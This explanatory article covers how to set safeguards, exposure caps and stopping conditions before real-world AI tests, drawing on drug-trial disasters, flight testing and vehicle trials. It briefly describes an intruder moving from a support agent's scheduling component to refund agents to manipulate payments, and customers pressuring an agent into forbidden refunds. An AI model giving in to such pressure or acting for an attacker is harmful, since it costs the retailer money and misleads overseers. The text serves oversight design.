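# Setting safeguards and stopping conditions before real-world tests of AI systems

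## What it means to set conditions before a test begins

A real-world test of an AI system is a time-limited trial in which the system's outputs or actions can affect people, property or other systems outside the laboratory. Examples include a hospital letting a diagnostic model sort the scans of actual patients and a carmaker sending an automated vehicle onto a public road. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the legal definition in the European Union's AI Act, which also covers only temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation.

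Organisations run real-world tests of AI systems because laboratory results do not settle how a system will behave in use. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that a new version of a system can pass a benchmark and still fail under a normal workload, or cause side effects that restoring the old version cannot undo. Real-world testing reveals such failures, but it also puts people at risk. Setting conditions means that the testers write down, before the first real case, what must be true for the test to start, how far it may go, what will pause or end it, and who decides.

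### An example and the basic terms

A hypothetical retailer wants to know whether an AI agent (a system that takes actions through tools over many steps) can handle its refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the refund policy, and approves or refuses the refund. It may pay up to $200 per request, and staff handle larger requests.

The agent can pay refunds that the policy forbids or refuse refunds that the retailer owes. Some customers will press it to pay forbidden refunds. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) includes a benchmark of 50 airline customer-service tasks, and in some of them a simulated customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable flight. Attackers could also exploit the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from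 five countries wrote together, describes an intruder who compromises a customer-support agent's scheduling component, moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds, and manipulates payments. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Whether $200 refunds qualify depends a good deal on how many the agent can pay before anyone notices, since a thousand fraudulent ones cost $200,000.

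The table below gives the basic terms, with an example of each from the retailer's test. The numbers are illustrations.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | A measure that makes harm in the test less likely or less severe | The payment software rejects any refund above $200 |
| Entry condition | Something the testers must show to be true before the test, or its next stage, may begin | Staff have cut off the agent's access to payments in a rehearsal |
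| Stage | A part of the test with its own limits on users, autonomy and duration, which begins only when the previous part has met its conditions | For two weeks the agent only recommends, and staff make every payment |
| Exposure cap | A fixed upper limit on how many people, cases or actions, or how much money, a stage can touch | The first stage in which the agent pays by itself ends after 500 requests |
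| Stopping condition | An event or measured level, on record before the test, that pauses or ends it | Reviewers confirm five forbidden refunds |
| Pause | A temporary halt for review, after which the test may resume, change or end | Staff handle all requests while reviewers look for the cause |
| Resume condition | What the testers must show before a paused test may restart | The corrected agent decides the same five requests properly |

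An exposure cap limits how much money the agent can pay out, even if nobody is watching. With 500 requests at no more than $200 each, the agent cannot pay out more than $100,000 in that stage. A stopping condition can end the stage much earlier, but only if someone counts the errors and acts on the count. Neither safeguard recovers money already paid out. The retailer can return to its old procedure at any time, which engineers call a rollback, but as Lonkar stresses, restoring an earlier configuration does not reverse what the system has already done in the outside world.

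Terminology varies between fields. In *When is a clinical trial halt not a clinical trial halt?* (2022), the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, uses "temporary halt" only for a safety stoppage that the organisers intend to lift. It also allows a shorter "pause" while they find out whether they need a halt. It accepts that others swap the two words, provided that each trial's plan makes the intention clear.

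### What a complete plan contains

Clinical trials offer the most developed model of a written plan. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* lists 34 items that a randomised trial's protocol should contain at a minimum. Chan, Boutron and colleagues (2025) settled on these items after surveying 317 people and holding a meeting of 30 experts. Much of the list also applies to AI tests. A complete plan for a real-world test has ten parts: purpose, scope, hazards, safeguards, entry conditions, measurements, stopping conditions, the people who decide, resume conditions, and a record of changes.

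The purpose is the question that the test should answer, for instance whether the agent makes no more errors than staff do on requests up to $200. The scope specifies which customers, countries, products, dates and version of the agent the test covers. Lonkar argues that a system should not modify itself during a trial, because the system being observed would then no longer be the one that passed the earlier checks.

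Testers should list hazards separately according to who bears them. A forbidden refund costs the retailer money, while a wrongful refusal costs the customer, and a single error rate could look acceptable while one of these errors became more common. Each safeguard should then address a particular hazard. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading the maturity of agents, includes human approval before actions with real-world effects, or constraints that keep a mistake from doing serious harm. Singapore's government gives similar advice in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which recommends limiting the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and defining the checkpoints at which a person must approve.

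Entry conditions should be checkable. The readiness checklist in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) opens with a system that records every step the agent takes, because without one nobody can work out afterwards why the agent failed. Measurements come next. They are easy to neglect, but a stopping condition is useless if nobody measures the quantity it depends on. Forbidden payments are fairly simple to count from the payment records. Wrongful refusals are harder to count because a customer who gives up may never complain, so reviewers would have to re-examine a sample of refusals.

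A plan also has to name the people who can act on the conditions for stopping and resuming. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the trial checklist, recommends that a protocol specify who has the ultimate authority to stop or modify the trial. The MHRA expects the sponsor of a halted trial to supply evidence that restarting is safe, and does not count the passing of time alone as evidence.

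The record of changes matters because plans change. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, investigators modify the approved protocol in 34% to 59% of trials and rarely acknowledge substantive changes in the final report. Reviews of industry trials attribute a third to a half of amendments to problems that more care at the start would have prevented. The retailer would record each change with its date, version number, reason and approver, and note whether the approver had already seen results.

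### A vague condition and a usable one

A condition such as "stop if serious problems arise" commits nobody to anything, because it doesn't say what counts as a problem, how bad a serious one is, who decides, or how long that person may take. Such wording is common even in medicine. *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* (Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues, 2016) describes the stopping guidelines in trial protocols as "often vague or unspecified". It reports that investigators usually state how many interim analyses they will run, but make little effort to say which findings on benefit and harm would justify stopping.

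A usable condition names an event, a measure, a level, a decision-maker and a time limit. The retailer might write:

> Reviewers re-check every payment against the refund policy by the end of the next working day. If they confirm five forbidden refunds before the agent has handled 500 requests, the payments manager on duty cuts off the agent's access to payments within one hour.

The event is a forbidden refund, the measure is the reviewers' count, and the level is five. People who disagree about how good the agent is can still agree on whether the manager has to act. The wording also makes it clear, as the vague version would not, that the agent can keep issuing refunds for up to a working day before anyone counts the fifth forbidden one.

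Doubtful cases need a rule too. The MHRA expects trials in healthy volunteers to stop after a "serious" adverse reaction in one person or "severe" reactions in two, and it counts any reaction that is at least possibly related to the drug. The retailer could likewise count a refund as forbidden whenever the reviewers cannot agree that the policy allows it.

A precise condition covers only the event it names, and Tyson and colleagues concede that definitive rules for all circumstances are impossible. A sensible plan therefore also lets a named person stop the test for reasons not on the list. The vague sentence is appropriate for this purpose, as a supplement to the precise conditions.

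### Why fix the conditions beforehand

Four arguments, some stronger than others, favour setting these conditions in advance over having the retailer watch the agent closely and use its own judgement.

People who have invested in a test tend to interpret ambiguous results in its favour. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) ran controlled experiments in which senior executives managed failing product launches, and found a strong bias towards continuing. Rules that the executives had chosen at launch did little to reduce this bias. A predetermined rule or a new decision-maker helped more, but neither eliminated it.

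A later experiment gives reason for caution even about that. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, asked business students whether to continue a product whose market share had slipped to 23.75%. Of those who had read that the share must be at least 25%, 72.6% chose to continue, compared with 50.8% of those given no such rule. The students seem to have treated the threshold as a target and a near miss as recoverable. Newcomers with no stake in the launch were also more likely to continue if they had read the rule (68.8% against 35.5%). These were classroom exercises about profit, but the more important detail is probably that the students were free to ignore the rule. A threshold that people are allowed to dispute when they decide can be worse than none. In the retailer's case, the manager should cut off the payments first, and the team can debate the cause afterwards.

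Checking results repeatedly creates a statistical problem, because someone who looks every day has many chances to mistake a run of luck for a real change. Under one common method, which *Sequential methods and trial protocols* tabulates, a trial with five analyses must hold each of them to a significance level of about 1.6% to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. A retailer will too often stop a sound agent if it acts on the first alarming day, or approve a bad one if it waits for a good week and then declares success. This problem arises when testers infer an underlying rate from a sample, so it has no bearing on a spending limit. For repeated monitoring, Lonkar accepts either statistical methods that remain valid under it or fixed operational limits.

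Consent is another reason to set conditions before a test, because people who agree to take part have not agreed to risks that the testers add later. Under the AI Act's definition in the European Commission's text, consent is informed when the person has learned of all aspects of the testing that are relevant to the decision to take part. The risks need not all be quantified, since patients in early drug trials agree to some that nobody can yet measure. But a customer who accepts that an agent will decide a $60 refund, with a right of appeal to a person, has not accepted a later version without the appeal. If the retailer never tells its customers about the agent, the exposure cap still protects them, but they have not consented to the test.

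Finally, outsiders need a written rule to check whether a decision followed the conditions set before the test. Without one, they could still judge that continuing was reckless, but they could not tell whether the retailer had quietly moved its limit from five forbidden refunds to fifteen. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, hold that an audit should compare a system's behaviour with a predefined set of standards, and they prefer outside assessors because these have fewer conflicts of interest. For AI in health care, Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI*, want developers to define the outcomes before they build the system, preferably in public, so that they cannot later substitute more convenient ones. These checks are effective only if someone acts on the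 findings, and Kim and colleagues note that audits of AI systems rarely lead to real accountability.

### How this differs from preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by depositing the hypothesis and planned analysis in a dated record before they see the data, which helps protect the accuracy of the findings. Setting conditions for a test also requires commitment before the results arrive, but stopping conditions are meant to protect the people in the test.

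Suppose the retailer preregisters the hypothesis that the agent will halve the average wait for a refund, with the measurement due after eight weeks. The retailer could follow that registration exactly and publish an honest result even if the agent wrongly refused refunds to 300 customers during the test, because nothing in the registration would require the retailer to stop.

The two aims can conflict. A test that stops early for harm may protect customers but leave the retailer with a poor estimate of how often the agent errs, because, as Tyson and colleagues explain, interim results extreme enough to stop a trial are likely to be more extreme than the results of a longer one. They still think it prudent to require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit. They add that a mistaken stop also harms future patients, who go without a treatment that works.

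The phrase "stopping rule" can be confusing because it refers both to rules that protect a study's inference and to rules that protect people from harm. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a study of when to restart a stalled coding agent, the researchers froze the task rule, intervention, outcome and stopping rule of each experiment before they saw its results. They note that this does not make a series of experiments, each prompted by the one before, equivalent to a single preregistered study. Their stopping rule protected the inference, not customers, since the agents were working on 19 old software issues from one code repository and no customer stood to lose money if a run went on too long. When a test involves customers or patients, one document can serve both purposes. The checklist of Chan and colleagues, for example, has items on statistical methods and separate ones on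 harms and on who makes the final decision to stop.

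## How clinical trials set their conditions

Developers test a new drug in people in phases. Phase 1 trials give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out which doses they tolerate. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Phase 4 studies monitor the drug after approval. The conditions change across the phases, from strict limits on single doses to periodic reviews of a large comparison.

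| Point in the sequence | What the protocol fixes beforehand |
|---|---|
| Before the first human dose | The starting dose and its justification, the maximum exposure, who may take part |
| Within the first group | How many people receive the drug first, how long the others wait, which reactions stop dosing |
| Between groups | The largest permitted increase in dose, the data that reviewers must see, who approves the next step |
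| Phase 2 | The doses to compare, the signs of benefit, the rules for dropping a dose |
| Phase 3 | Eligibility, the main outcome, the number of patients, the timing of interim reviews and the boundaries for stopping |

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) describes two main ways to derive a starting dose. Researchers can find the highest exposure that causes no adverse effects in animals, convert it to a human equivalent, and divide by a safety factor. Or they can use tests on human cells, among other data, to estimate the lowest exposure that should have any biological effect in people. The less certain they are that the animal results apply to humans, the stronger the case for the second method. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose expected to have a pharmacological effect.

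Trials in healthy volunteers generally require participants to have normal vital signs, heart tracings and laboratory values. This excludes people who are more likely to be harmed, and it makes harm easier to recognise, since an irregular heartbeat is hard to attribute to the drug in someone who already had one. Phase 3 trials usually admit a wider range of people, because the results have to apply to ordinary patients.

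The rules on reportable events distinguish "serious" reactions from "severe" ones. A reaction is serious if it has grave consequences, such as death, a threat to life or admission to hospital, and severe if it is intense. A brief faint that puts someone in hospital is therefore serious, even though a severe headache that passes is not. When a serious reaction is unexpected and possibly due to the drug, the sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial) must send an expedited report to regulators and ethics committees.

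### The 3+3 rule

Once the first group has tolerated the starting dose, researchers need a rule for raising it. Cancer trials have long used one called "3+3". Cancer drugs are often toxic at useful doses, so researchers look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. The European Medicines Agency considers that aim inappropriate in trials with healthy volunteers.

The researchers give a dose to three patients and wait, often for several weeks. If none of them has a severe side effect of a kind defined in the protocol, the next three patients receive the next dose up. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the researchers raise the dose only if none of those three has such a side effect. If two or more patients at the same dose have one, the researchers stop raising the dose.

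Let *p* be the true proportion of patients whom the dose would harm. The chance that all three patients escape harm is (1 − p)³. The chance that exactly one is harmed is 3p(1 − p)², and the next three must then all escape, which again has probability (1 − p)³. The chance of going up is therefore

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

| True rate of severe side effects | None of the first 3 harmed | 1 of 3 harmed, then none of 3 | Chance of going up |
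|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 17.7% | 91% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 15.1% | 49% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 4.7% | 17% |

If a dose harms 30% of patients, the rule approves a step up to a higher dose about half the time, and if it harms 50%, about one time in six. The rule can't do much better with so few people, because even if a dose harmed 63% of patients, three in a row would be unharmed about 5% of the time.

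Some of the protection comes from repeating the rule at each dose. If three successive doses harm 10%, 30% and 50% of patients, the chance of passing all three is 0.91 × 0.49 × 0.17, or about 8%. This calculation assumes that each patient's reaction is independent of the others' and that the harm appears before the researchers decide on the next step. In two trials in healthy volunteers, harm appeared after the next people had already received the drug.

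### London, 2006: ten minutes between volunteers

TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulated the immune system's T cells directly. On 13 March 2006 the contract research company Parexel gave it to people for the first time, in a rented unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the first infusion began at 8 a.m., the others followed at ten-minute intervals, and each took three to six minutes.

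Five of the men developed severe headaches, after a median of 60 minutes and no sooner than 50. By then the staff had given the drug to all or nearly all of the group. Fever, vomiting and falling blood pressure followed as the men's immune systems released large amounts of signalling molecules called cytokines. Within 12 to 16 hours all six were critically ill, with injured lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, although one spent 21 days in intensive care.

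The gap between volunteers was too short to protect them. If a reaction takes an hour to appear and someone receives the drug every ten minutes, about six people will have received it before the first falls ill. With a gap of several hours, the staff could have seen the first man's reaction before treating anyone else.

The danger had been foreseen. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes a letter to the ethics committee, on the sponsor's notepaper, that described the risk of a cytokine reaction as low but not completely excluded. Neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the interval between volunteers' doses. The volunteers' information sheet said that dosing would be staggered "for practical reasons", so the spacing in the protocol was apparently a matter of scheduling.

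The starting dose was also too high. According to a review article, *TGN1412*, the researchers had based it on a fraction of the dose predicted to cause no adverse effects, and small differences between the human and primate targets may explain why the drug was so much more potent in people. Spacing out participants' doses matters most when the starting dose is miscalculated, because it still limits how many people are harmed.

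CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a British government expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended giving the first dose in trials of this type to only one person, then waiting long enough for reactions to develop before dosing anyone else. The Royal Statistical Society wanted every first-in-human protocol to justify the interval between participants' doses. It also wanted protocols to state how long safety results take to come back from the laboratory. This was sensible because the London volunteers' eight-hour blood samples had gone to an off-site laboratory, and the results weren't available as the men deteriorated.

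### Rennes, 2016: a sixth dose

The second trial tested BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks an enzyme called FAAH. Its Portuguese maker, Bial, hoped it would treat pain. A French company, Biotrial, ran the trial in Rennes. Sixty-four volunteers took part in the single-dose groups, at doses of up to 100 mg, without serious harm. Further groups then took the drug daily for ten days, at 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and finally 50 mg. Each group had six people on the drug and two on placebo.

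On the evening of 10 January 2016, after the fifth daily dose of 50 mg, one volunteer went to hospital in a serious condition. At 8 a.m. the next day, Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose. The first volunteer died. Four of the others developed neurological symptoms, which two still had when they left hospital.

d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), in *Enquete sur des incidents graves*, investigated for the French social affairs inspectorate. They concluded that the protocol broke no regulation or recommendation, and that it nevertheless gave the volunteers too little protection. It contained a threshold for suspending dose increases, which was severe events in at least half the group. It had no threshold for serious events, and it did not say when to suspend dosing within a group. One volunteer's admission to hospital therefore triggered nothing automatically, and the staff had to use their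 judgement.

The inspectors found three major failings. Biotrial gave the other volunteers the sixth dose without asking the hospital about the first volunteer, when a call would have revealed that he had deteriorated overnight. It did not tell the others about his condition or ask whether they still consented, although French law requires renewed consent after such an event. Dosing stopped on 11 January, but Bial and Biotrial did not inform the regulator until the 14th. CenterWatch's *Biotrial contests Marisol Touraine's statement, disagrees with IGAS* reports that Biotrial contested the inspectorate's conclusions.

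A committee set up by the French medicines agency (ANSM) examined the drug's pharmacology, and its *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) shows that the dose escalation had gone wrong earlier. Animal data had suggested that people would need 10 to 40 mg to block the enzyme completely, but 5 mg was almost enough in the volunteers. The planned maximum of 100 mg was therefore about 20 times the effective dose, yet nobody revised it. Each dose was double the previous one until the last, which was 2.5 times the one before. The committee thought the increases should have become smaller as the doses got higher.

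The data also arrived too late. When the 50 mg group started, the latest available measurements of how the drug built up in the blood came from the 10 mg group. Later analysis showed that above about 20 mg a day, blood levels rose faster than the dose. The reviewers could not have known this, because the protocol allowed them to proceed with results from two groups back.

The two investigations disagree about whether Biotrial recognised a possible link with the drug when the volunteer went to hospital. The inspectors state that it did, while the ANSM committee infers from the continued dosing that it did not at first. The inspectors' version probably deserves more weight, because their task was to establish who did what and the committee expressly left such matters to them. If they are right, a rule that stopped dosing after any serious reaction possibly due to the drug would have spared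 five people the sixth dose. Those five would still have had five doses each, however, and nobody can say how many would have escaped injury.

### What the 2017 guideline requires

*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* recounts how the London trial led to a European guideline in 2007 and the Rennes trial led to its revision. The revised guideline took effect in February 2018. Sponsors may depart from parts of it if they give scientific reasons.

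Several provisions correspond closely to what went wrong. Normally, one person in each group receives the drug first, along with one on placebo if the trial uses it, and reviewers examine the results before anyone else receives a dose. The next group cannot start until reviewers have seen the previous group's data, which may lack some measurements of the drug's effects but must include all the safety data. The protocol must state the largest permitted dose increase between groups and a maximum exposure for each part of the trial. Reviewers compare that maximum with the highest exposure in any individual, because an average could hide one person in danger.

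Changes that increase risk are harder to make than changes that reduce it. A protocol may allow the sponsor to lengthen a review between doses, but shortening one always requires a substantial amendment, which the regulator must approve. If a dose has triggered a stopping rule, the sponsor may test only lower doses.

The guideline also requires unambiguous rules for stopping dosing immediately, with separate rules for an individual, a group, dose increases and the whole trial. In healthy volunteers, these must include at least the MHRA's limits of one serious reaction or two severe ones in the same group. The table compares the limit for severe reactions with the Rennes threshold and with 3+3. It assumes that six people receive the drug, that the two on placebo have no severe reactions, and that one person's reaction does not affect another's.

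| True rate of severe reactions | 3+3 halts escalation | Rennes threshold (4 of the group of 8) | 2017 limit (2 in the group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 30% | 51% | 7% | 58% |
| 50% | 83% | 34% | 89% |

The Rennes threshold would have stopped the escalation only about a third of the time even if the drug had caused severe reactions in half of those who took it. The newer limit would stop escalation of such a drug nine times in ten. It also produces more false stops, since a drug that severely affects only 10% of people would trigger it about one time in nine. These extra stops seem acceptable in a phase 1 trial, because healthy volunteers get no medical benefit from continuing and a halt for review may delay the sponsor by only a few weeks.

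The protocol also specifies whether each rule ends or suspends dosing. Dosing may restart without new approval only if conditions written down beforehand fully cover the review's conclusion.

### The data monitoring committee

Reviewers can learn much less from a single event in a phase 3 trial. With several thousand sick patients, some will die whatever they take, so the reviewers have to compare the groups. Usually neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug, and the sponsor should not know either. Twelve deaths among 2,000 patients could be six in each group or ten in one and two in the other, and only someone with access to the unblinded results can tell which.

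A data monitoring committee has that access. It is a small group of clinicians and at least one statistician, independent of the sponsor, who review the accumulating results at planned intervals. Under ICH E6(R3), the current international standard for conducting trials, which the International Council for Harmonisation adopted in 2025, the committee recommends whether the sponsor should continue, modify or stop the trial. The American regulator, the FDA, issued a draft guidance in February 2024, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, to replace its 2006 text. Small or short trials often have no committee, and their protocols should explain why they don't need one, according to the SPIRIT 2025 checklist of Chan and colleagues.

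The committee works under a charter, which it should agree on before seeing any comparative results. The charter lists the members and their conflicts of interest, and specifies when the committee meets, what the reports contain, which statistical boundaries apply, and who receives the recommendations. A statistician outside the sponsor's trial team normally prepares the unblinded reports. Meetings often have an open part, in which the sponsor can discuss recruitment and data quality, and a closed part for the committee alone.

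Keeping interim results confidential protects the trial as well as the patients. A sponsor who knew that the drug was doing slightly better than the placebo might change the trial's main outcome or size to favor the drug, and doctors who knew might stop enrolling patients because some would receive the placebo.

The sponsor decides whether to follow the committee's recommendation, because the sponsor is legally responsible for the trial. This is a weakness, since the sponsor also has the most to lose from stopping. Putting the recommendation in writing makes it harder for the sponsor to ignore it quietly. Regulators can also suspend a trial's authorisation, as the MHRA did for the TGN1412 trial the day after the infusions.

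The boundaries in a charter specify how large a difference would normally justify stopping at each review. Committees treat them as guidance, and SPIRIT 2025 uses the term "stopping guidelines". A boundary usually covers one outcome, but the committee sees all of them. A drug could cross the boundary for preventing heart attacks while deaths from bleeding were rising, or another trial could report a new danger the week before the meeting.

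The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial of hormone therapy in 16,608 women after menopause, shows how a monitoring board can combine stopping boundaries with judgement. In May 2002 its board recommended stopping the trial after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5. The increase in breast cancers had crossed the boundary for harm. The board also considered an index of the main benefits and risks, which indicated that the therapy was doing more harm than good overall.

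Liang found that people free to ignore a threshold may treat it as a target. Discretion is safer with a monitoring committee because its members, unlike Liang's students, have no product to defend and gain nothing from continuing. Under the Rennes protocol, however, the investigator and the sponsor decided jointly on each dose increase. For early trials, the European Medicines Agency asks sponsors only to consider including independent experts in the review group, though it does require the group's written conclusions before the trial proceeds.

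### When a trial stops early because the drug works

Committees also recommend stopping when a treatment looks so effective that withholding it from the comparison group seems wrong. Trials stopped for this reason tend to overestimate the treatment's benefit. In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but were not stopped early. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials showed a treatment cutting the risk of death by 20%, the stopped ones would typically show a cut of about 43%. The gap was largest when the stopped trial had recorded fewer than 500 events, and it was not significantly smaller in trials with a formal stopping rule.

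A small example shows why this happens. Suppose a drug gives the better result in 60% of matched pairs of patients. A trial plans to study 20 pairs but will stop after ten if the drug has given the better result in at least nine. About 4.6% of such trials will stop early, and they will report an average success rate of 91%. This average is well above 60% because a trial stops early only if, by chance, the drug does unusually well in the first ten pairs.

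Several statisticians objected that the comparison exaggerates the problem, and Schou and Marschner (2013) developed the point mathematically in *Meta-analysis of clinical trials with early stopping*. Trials with lucky early results are more likely to stop, so the completed trials tend to understate the effect. In the example, trials that run to 20 pairs report an average of 59.2%, slightly below the true 60%. Pooling the pairs from all the trials, stopped and completed, gives exactly 60% in the long run, while leaving out the stopped trials would bias the result downward.

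The objection is sound, but a reader of a single small trial that stopped early should still expect the true benefit to be smaller than the reported one. Committees can reduce this overestimation by waiting until many events have occurred before the first review and by demanding very strong evidence at the early reviews.

### What carries over to AI

*What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (Begoli, Bridges and colleagues, 2021) proposes four phases for testing AI tools that defend computer networks. Experts first assess the design with small tests. The tool then faces known malicious software in a controlled environment, followed by large-scale trials in an environment that imitates a working network. In the fourth phase, an organisation deploys the tool, monitors it, and can recall it. These phases differ from those of drug trials, in which people take the drug from phase 1 onwards. The tool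 does not protect a live network until the fourth phase, and the proposal does not require that deployment to start small. The researchers' own testing programme includes a limited real-world pilot, which is closer to the medical model, but they had not yet carried it out.

AI tests can easily adopt a small first exposure, since an operator can limit an agent to a few customers or a single hospital ward. They can also space out starts, as long as the gap is longer than harm takes to become visible. At the retailer in the earlier example, reviewers check each refund by the end of the next working day. An agent that handles a request every five minutes for eight hours a day will decide 96 more requests within one working day. The retailer could hold the first few requests until the review is finished and then speed up, as a phase 1 trial doses one volunteer before the rest.

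The independent review used in clinical trials also suits tests of AI systems. An outside group could see the error counts and recommend a halt under a charter written beforehand. It would need direct access to the records, because a group that sees only the developer's summary can't judge the test independently of the developer.

Other parts of the method have no clear equivalent. Drug doses lie on a scale where more of the same substance generally has more effect, so researchers can choose a low dose. An AI system's exposure has several dimensions. Doubling the number of customers roughly doubles the number of errors, but letting an agent that pays refunds also change delivery addresses may introduce a new kind of error. Nobody can say whether adding that permission amounts to a step of 2 or 2.5, and a clean record without it is little evidence of how the agent will perform with it.

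The 3+3 calculation also depends on patients reacting independently of one another. Every copy of an AI model shares the same flaws, so a trick that works on the refund agent may work for every customer who learns it. Three harmless cases are therefore even weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than for a drug.

People who design drug trials assume that the compound will stay the same, and under the 2017 guideline, sponsors should show that the material tested in animals represents what people will receive. An AI supplier, however, can change a model from one day to the next.

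A drug's harms mostly fall on the person who took it, who has consented and whom doctors are monitoring, but an automated vehicle can injure a pedestrian who never agreed to the test. Testers need a way to detect harm to people outside the test, and medical eligibility rules and consent forms do little to protect those people.

AI tests have some advantages over drug trials. Staff can cut off an agent's access in seconds, whereas a drug stays in the body after the last dose. They can also rerun the case that went wrong repeatedly on a copy of the agent with no connection to the outside world. The doctors at Rennes could not do this, and months later the ANSM committee still could not say which of two likely mechanisms had caused the injuries.

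## How flight tests and road trials of automated vehicles set their limits

Speed, altitude, weight and the tightness of a turn all affect the danger of a test flight, so testers can't simply raise one variable, as they would a drug dose. Two of these factors can be harmless separately but fatal together. Test pilots call the combinations in which an aircraft may safely fly its flight envelope, and they widen it in small steps. Companies that test automated vehicles also expand in steps, from a few streets in good weather to whole cities, but they test on public roads among people who haven't agreed to take part.

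### Widening the limits of an aircraft

Flutter shows why the steps have to be small. It is a vibration of the wing or tail that draws energy from the passing air. Below a critical speed the vibration dies away after a gust, but above it the vibration grows and can tear the wing off within seconds. Engineers calculate this speed before the first flight, but they may be wrong. So the crew flies well below it and shakes the wing with a sharp movement of the controls, while engineers on the ground measure how quickly the vibration fades. If the measurement matches the prediction, the crew flies a little faster next time. If the vibration lasts longer than predicted, they stop and find out why.

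The 3+3 rule in cancer trials is based on counting patients whom a dose has already harmed, whereas flutter testers stop based on a measurement that changes before anything breaks. The retailer with the refund agent could get a similar early warning by counting how often the agent attempts a refund above $200. The payment software blocks these attempts, so the retailer loses no money on them, but a rising count would be a good reason to keep the agent at its present stage.

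In flight testing, each combination of conditions and manoeuvre is a test point. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *The Air Force Flight Test Center Test Safety Review Process* describes how planners identify the hazards specific to a test and then add controls to make those hazards less likely. The committee's later *Flight Test Operational Guidance* (2017) also asks testers to put the events in a logical, incremental order. In civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first issued its own order on flight test risk management after an accident in 1996 killed one of its flight testers, according to a talk on the order's history, the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Update on FAA Order 4040.26 Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management*. The current version, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021), applies to everyone who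 takes part in certification flight tests.

The crew carries the plan in flight on test cards. The U.S. Air Force specifies the minimum contents of a card at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and requires more on cards for dives that leave a safety margin of less than eight seconds. The table shows an example card for one flutter test point, with invented numbers.

| Entry on the card | Example |
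|---|---|
| Aircraft configuration | No external stores, half fuel |
| Initial conditions | 20,000 feet, 350 knots, smooth air |
| Technique | One sharp movement of the controls, then hands still |
| Allowable data band | 345 to 355 knots |
| Test limit | 360 knots |
| Tolerance for ending the manoeuvre | Vibration still visible after three seconds |

The data band determines which measurements are usable, while the test limit determines when the crew must stop. At 357 knots the crew is safe but has to repeat the point because the measurement was taken at the wrong speed. At 361 knots the crew must end the manoeuvre, even if the data look excellent. AI testers could easily confuse the two, for instance by treating a day of unusual customer traffic as a safety problem when it only makes the comparison unreliable.

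Before the flight, a safety review board examines the plan, and a separate official approves the test. A recent revision of the U.S. Air Force instruction on these reviews discourages that official from attending the board's meeting. The revision's summary gives no reason, but people probably raise doubts more freely when the person who wants a decision is absent.

During the manoeuvre, engineers warn the crew as a measurement approaches its limit. USAF Test Pilot School's *Flight Test Brevity Codes* favours a call that names the correction, such as "decrease" followed by the parameter, because a pilot told only to check something may look at the gauge and still not know what to do. If the correction fails, somebody calls "terminate", "abort" or "knock it off", and the crew stops.

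In the U.S. Navy's *Knock-it-Off (KIO)/Terminate*, a training text for formation flying, anyone can call "terminate", regardless of rank. The text also lists situations in which crews must call "knock it off", such as when they approach a minimum altitude or the edge of the area. This gives them time to stop before they cross the limit. They must also make the call when a pilot loses situational awareness (a clear picture of what is happening), even if the aircraft is flying perfectly well.

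USAF Test Pilot School's *Multiservice Codes Applicable to Flight Test* defines "joker" as a fuel level at which the crew must decide how to continue, and sets a lower level at which they automatically end the test and fly home. The retailer could similarly review the test at three forbidden refunds and cut off payments at five, so that the manager has some warning.

### California's permit stages

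Automated vehicles have the longest record of public trials of any AI system that acts in the physical world. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo, Google's sister company, began road tests in 2009 and made its first public-road trip without a human driver in 2015. By 2020 its vehicles had driven more than 20 million miles, mostly with a trained operator in the driver's seat.

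The operational design domain, the counterpart of the flight envelope, is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system may operate. It can cover roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A company might start with surface streets in one district, at up to 35 miles per hour, in daylight and without dense fog.

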